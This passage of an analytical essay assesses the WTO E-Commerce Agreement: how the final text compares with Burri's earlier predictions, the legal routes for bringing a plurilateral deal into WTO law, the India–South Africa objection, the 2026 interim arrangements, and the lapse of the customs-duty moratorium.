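| Electronic invoicing | Doable | Legal recognition binding, unless domestic law provides otherwise; compatible systems encouraged (Article 7) |
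| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | Under negotiation | Binding ban (Article 11) |
| Telecommunications | Under negotiation | Mostly binding rules on competition and regulators (Article 21 and annex) |
| Personal data protection | A hard challenge | Binding duty to have a legal framework, with no set standard (Article 16) |
| Market access for services | Uncertain | Missing |
| Source code | Uncertain | Missing |
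| Equal treatment of digital products | Among the most contentious | Missing |
| Data flows and localisation | Unlikely | Missing |

Burri's sorting of the topics held up well. The topics still open when she wrote are the better test of it, since listing the eight agreed articles was hardly a prediction. All three "doable" topics are in the text, while both uncertain ones and the data clauses were dropped.

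The draft of December 2022 had an annex with twelve leftover topics, including equal treatment of digital products and market access for services. Burri also made a riskier guess, suggesting that this annex might be a "graveyard" for provisions that members would eventually drop. She was mostly right, but the exchange of customs data through a single entry point survived as Article 9 and electronic payments as Article 10. Logistics services and competition in digital markets remain only as subjects on which governments may cooperate.

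Most of the softer provisions in the WTO text use the words "shall endeavour". A party has to try, but another government would find it very hard to prove that it had not. Some of these provisions are weaker than the CPTPP's. For example, the CPTPP obliges its members to follow the principles of a United Nations model law on electronic commerce, while parties to the E-Commerce Agreement need only endeavour to do so. The WTO text is stronger on customs forms. CPTPP members need only try to accept electronic versions, while parties to the E-Commerce Agreement must accept them unless their domestic law requires paper.

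The strongest commitment is Article 11, which permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the parties. It defines a transmission to include its content, so the ban covers a streamed film as well as the signal that carries it. For the countries that join, this definition settles a question that the WTO-wide moratorium left open until it lapsed. Governments can still charge internal taxes such as value-added tax. The parties will review the article in the fifth year, but as Jose and Kaukab point out, they can change it only by consensus.

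The privacy article is modest but slightly firmer than the CPTPP's. Its footnote does not mention voluntary promises by companies among the ways to comply. Under the article, parties should also encourage ways to make their privacy systems compatible, including recognition of one another's rules. The final text thus mentions the mechanisms Burri had called for, but it obliges no one to create them.

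Her warning about exceptions only partly came true. The text adopts the general and security exceptions of GATT and GATS, and its privacy exception has a condition that a panel could examine. The exception for Indigenous peoples is closer to self-judging, because it covers measures that a party "considers necessary" to treat them more favourably. A panel could still ask whether such a measure was an excuse for discrimination. The exception partly addresses the concern that the Waitangi Tribunal raised about the CPTPP.

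Negotiators could keep the exceptions fairly narrow partly because they had removed the clauses that would have needed the widest ones. The agreement is hard to enforce mainly because its wording is soft and the Appellate Body is vacant. Developing countries can also postpone provisions they select for up to five years, with a possible two-year extension, and nobody can bring a case against a least developed country for the first seven years.

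*Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*, a commentary from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), welcomes the ban on customs duties but finds the text insufficient for businesses and consumers in several respects. Companies often name fragmented data rules as a key obstacle to trade, and the agreement does little about them. Article 35 allows the parties to negotiate the missing topics later but sets no start date.

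## How an agreement among some members can enter the WTO

By July 2024 the participants had a text but no agreed way to make it WTO law. Burri explains in the Georgetown article that they had avoided the subject during the talks so that it would not delay the negotiations on substance. Any group of states can sign a treaty, but making it part of the WTO is harder because members outside the group may have a say. Burri compares the possible routes, and none suits the agreement well.

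### Four legal routes

The E-Commerce Agreement could enter the WTO through Annex 4 of the founding treaty, which lists the organization's plurilateral agreements. The annex seems a natural fit because its agreements create duties and rights only for the members that join them. A country that joins the one on government procurement, for example, opens its public contracts only to companies from the other parties. Ministers can add an agreement to the annex "exclusively by consensus" under Article X:9, so even a government that does not intend to join can block it. Burri thought this route unlikely to succeed, since she expected India and South Africa, among others, to object.

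Governments can avoid that veto by changing their own schedules of tariff ceilings and services commitments. The participants in the Information Technology Agreement did this when they abolished tariffs on products such as computers. Because of most-favoured-nation treatment, the zero tariffs benefit every WTO member, including those that kept their own tariffs. Such a deal is attractive only if the participants account for enough of the trade to tolerate free riders, so trade lawyers call it a critical mass agreement. Panama has asked to join the 2015 expansion of the Information Technology Agreement, according to the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026).

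The telecommunications Reference Paper extended the method from tariffs to regulation. It is a short set of rules that, among other things, bars dominant telephone companies from shutting out competitors. Governments that accepted it added it to their services schedules as an "additional commitment" under GATS Article XVIII, which covers matters such as standards and licensing. The E-Commerce Agreement's telecommunications annex repeats much of the Reference Paper. In 2021, the participants in another joint initiative, on the domestic regulation of services, also chose to set out their rules in a reference paper.

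Members don't need a consensus to improve their schedules. Burri points to a certification procedure from 2000 that gives them considerable leeway, and to the long dispute over the EU's banana imports, in which the Appellate Body confirmed that changing a schedule requires no formal amendment. But a rule about electronic customs forms has no obvious place in a list of services commitments, and members cannot use their schedules to alter one another's rights. Burri therefore suggested a hybrid. Participants would put the parts about goods and services into their schedules and the remaining regulatory rules into a separate reference paper.

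A preferential agreement outside the WTO needs nobody else's consent, but its parties may treat one another better than other WTO members only if they meet certain conditions. GATT requires them to free "substantially all the trade" between them, and GATS requires "substantial sectoral coverage". A treaty about digital trade alone could fail both tests, since most goods are not digital and companies supply digital services mainly from abroad rather than through local branches. States have concluded digital economy agreements anyway, some of them unconnected to any wider trade deal.

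Members could amend GATT and GATS to allow preferential agreements for a single sector. If they could not reach consensus, the WTO's founding treaty would let them decide by a two-thirds majority. Burri put this at about 108 members, roughly 20 more than were taking part in the talks. A majority of that size is possible, but WTO members strongly dislike voting. Amendments can also leave neighbours under different rules, because some governments never ratify them. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of the intellectual property agreement, which applies in amended form in Côte d'Ivoire but in its original form in neighbouring Ghana.

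### The objection from India and South Africa

In February 2021 India and South Africa submitted a paper arguing that the joint initiatives were inconsistent with WTO law. They accepted that any group of members may discuss any subject informally, but argued that ministers had to adopt the result by consensus before it could enter the WTO's legal framework. They said this applied even if the participants offered the benefits to all members and wrote the result only into their own schedules.

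Burri agrees with them about Annex 4 but disagrees about schedules, where the rules on certification and the banana ruling contradict their view. She also says they ignore or confuse the different kinds of agreement among some members. For instance, the deals on telecommunications and financial services entered WTO law without going through Annex 4.

India and South Africa had argued that these precedents were different. In their view, the Information Technology Agreement was lawful because it lowered tariffs without changing any rules. The telecommunications talks did produce rules, but they had a mandate from the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. This difference helps to explain why the earlier deal met less resistance, but it is weaker as a legal argument because Article XVIII lets members negotiate additional commitments without requiring a mandate from the whole membership.

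They also accused the participants of "subverting" the 1998 Work Programme, which gave no mandate to negotiate. But the lack of a mandate in one forum does not stop governments from negotiating in another.

Their best argument was that rules on electronic commerce affect goods, investment measures, intellectual property and customs procedures as well as services, so participants could not simply write them all into their GATS schedules. Burri's hybrid is partly a response to this problem, though she doesn't work out which clause would go where. China, a participant in the talks, had also asked how the new rules would relate to existing WTO rules, and held that the existing rules must prevail in a conflict. Article 3 of the final text largely meets that concern by preserving the parties' existing rights and obligations.

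India and South Africa's broader fear was that groups of members would get used to making rules without the rest, and that WTO members would stop deciding together. Burri replies that the two governments confuse WTO law with WTO practice, since the treaty allows votes on amendments and each government has a veto mainly by habit. She is right about the law, but a habit that nearly every member wants to keep is almost as hard to change as a legal rule. Her stronger reply is that if objectors block every route into the WTO, the participants may make their agreement outside it, which would do the damage that India and South Africa say they want to prevent.

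### From Annex 4 to interim arrangements

The participants first tried to add the agreement to Annex 4, a route Burri had rightly doubted. According to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), they asked the General Council on 18 February 2025 and again on 16 December 2025, but the Council could not reach consensus.

On 28 March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members declared that they would bring the agreement into force among themselves and keep asking for it to be added to Annex 4. Some accounts say 67 because they count the EU as well as its 27 member states. The United States did not join the declaration. Australia, Japan and Singapore put the group's share of world trade at about 70 percent in their press release *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (DFAT, 2026).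 The members that opened the negotiations in 2019 had accounted for over 90 percent. Nigeria, the only African state taking part when the talks began, is not among the 66, but Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, The Gambia and Mauritius are.

The agreement enters into force 30 days after the WTO receives the 45th acceptance, and only for the members that have accepted it. An acceptance by the EU counts as 27, so the EU and 18 of the other 39 participants would be enough. Without the EU, those 39 could not reach 45 unless more countries joined. Any WTO member may join, and a party may leave at 60 days' notice. A party may also refuse to apply the agreement to a particular country when either of them joins.

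The participants also had to replace the WTO's dispute settlement, which Burri had expected a treaty outside the organisation to lose. An annex for the interim period incorporates the WTO's procedures and gives the Dispute Settlement Body's role to a committee of the parties. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to three arbitrators, who should decide within 90 days and whose award is final. It therefore can't block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. The arbitrators normally come from a pool that a group of WTO members had already set up as a substitute for that body.

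This removes one of the main obstacles to enforcing the 2024 text, at least on paper, but the remedies look weaker than the WTO's. In ordinary WTO disputes, a government that ignores a ruling may face retaliation under other agreements, such as higher tariffs on its goods. The interim annex replaces the procedures' references to WTO agreements with references to the E-Commerce Agreement alone, so the winning side could apparently suspend only its obligations under that agreement. Threatening to stop accepting electronic invoices from a country's exporters, for example, would put little pressure on most governments.

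If members added the agreement to Annex 4, the interim annex would no longer apply to new disputes, and the ordinary WTO procedures would replace it. If the Appellate Body still had no judges, a losing government could again appeal to it, unless both sides had separately agreed to arbitration. For now, the agreement therefore has a better appeal system outside WTO law than it would have inside it.

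### Is it a WTO agreement?

On 10 June 2026 the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, sent the participants a certified copy of the agreement as its depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's original text and receives the acceptances. *WTO: DG accused of legitimising "illegal" JSI E-Commerce Agreement* (Kanth, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which is critical of the initiative, quoted unnamed trade envoys who considered this a gross violation of the WTO Agreement, the organization's founding treaty. The WTO Secretariat answered that customary international law and United Nations practice supported her decision, and that nothing in the WTO Agreement prevented her from being depositary for other treaties.

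The General Council discussed the arrangements in May and debated them at length on 14 and 15 July. India asked about the institutional basis for operating them without consensus and about the new committee. Pakistan reportedly had no problem with the agreement's substance but objected to using the Director-General and the Secretariat without consulting members. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the critics included governments that normally support agreements among some members. The United States said the E-Commerce Agreement "is not a WTO agreement", while China and Singapore defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala defended her own role but urged the participants to settle their position with the other members. The group's coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September.

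The American statement correctly describes the agreement's present status, regardless of the title of the conveners' press release. The interim annex applies only until members add the agreement to the WTO Agreement. But a treaty outside WTO law can still be lawful, and this one creates no obligations for anyone who hasn't accepted it.

The use of WTO staff is a harder question. Keeping a treaty's documents is clerical work, and the Secretariat's defence of it is convincing. But under Article 36 the Secretariat also services the agreement, and all WTO members pay for the Secretariat. Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand trade law academic whom Kanth quotes, warns that governments will have no reason to seek consensus under Article X:9 if they can get the same services without it. She exaggerates somewhat, since the participants still want Annex 4 status and have asked for it twice. But they have less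 reason to seek it if they already have a depositary, a secretariat and a way to settle disputes.

The United States does not reject all small-group deals. Kanth reports that before the Yaoundé conference, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had proposed "interim plurilaterals", temporary agreements that some members could make without full consensus.

India's position may also be changing. On 16 September it circulated principles for "guardrails" under which members could accept plurilateral agreements, a few days after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies called for "appropriate pathways" for them. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has really softened its position. India is under pressure partly because it has blocked a separate agreement on investment that 131 members support, 94 of them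 developing economies. Members would still have to turn the principles into safeguards, perhaps as part of a much larger reform package. Even then, India's consent would not be enough, because any other member, including the United States and Pakistan, could still object.

Meanwhile the participants are trying to collect acceptances. At a meeting on 9 June, Singapore's ambassador called mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target" for the 45 acceptances, and Chile said it would soon join the interim arrangements. Switzerland opened a public consultation on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027. Hediger (2026), in *Neues Abkommen für den digitalen Handel*, an article in the Swiss magazine *Computerworld*, gives the case for joining now, which is that Swiss companies would otherwise be at a disadvantage against competitors from other parties. The consultation leaves Switzerland little time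 to finish by mid-2027, though the others could reach 45 without it. By mid-November there appear to have been no reports of any government depositing an acceptance.

### After the moratorium

The Yaoundé conference ended on 30 March without extending the moratorium on customs duties. Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to Farge's Reuters report, *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026). Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) describes the extension as almost the only substantive decision before ministers. Many ministers may have left before it was taken. Cameroon, the host, later wrote that most leave such conferences after about two days, before the decisions begin.

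By 2 April, 23 members had agreed not to impose the duties anyway. They included Britain and Japan, which are among the 66, and the United States and Mexico, which are not. So the United States supports a ban on these duties but has stayed out of the agreement that contains one.

One could argue that the end of the moratorium also defeats the permanent ban in Article 11 of the E-Commerce Agreement. On this view, the moratorium was a decision of the whole membership, so every member regained its freedom to charge duties when it lapsed, and a smaller group cannot take that freedom away. Article 3 seems to support this argument, because it provides that nothing in the agreement diminishes a party's rights under the WTO Agreement.

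The lapse of the WTO moratorium does not stop the parties from keeping their ban on duties on electronic transmissions among themselves, because a member that is free to charge a duty can also promise not to. A country that may charge 30 percent on imported cars under WTO rules can promise not to charge a partner anything, and governments make such promises in every preferential trade agreement. Many of those agreements already banned duties on electronic transmissions when WTO members as a whole had only a temporary ban. The moratorium had also left members' rights under the WTO agreements unchanged, so its lapse did not create a new right for Article 3 to protect. If Article 3 did protect a right to charge these duties despite the ban, the ban would have no effect, and treaty interpreters try to avoid such results.

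Article 11 binds nobody until the agreement enters into force, so for a year or more the participants have to rely on other treaties, the pledge by the 23 and their own restraint. Even then, it covers only transmissions between the parties. Brazil and Turkey, which have not joined, could tax a film streamed from Japan unless another commitment stopped them.

A party that wanted to tax outsiders would have less freedom than Article 11 suggests. Suppose Argentina, one of the 66, charged a duty on Turkish television series but exempted Japanese ones. Turkey has no rights under the E-Commerce Agreement, but it could invoke most-favoured-nation treatment under the older WTO rules, which Article 3 leaves in place. Argentina could not easily rely on the exception for preferential agreements, because the E-Commerce Agreement does not free substantially all trade. The judges would have to decide whether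 a streamed series is a good or a service. Turkey would have a strong case if it were a good. If it were a service, the result could depend on whether Argentina had listed an exemption for audiovisual services.
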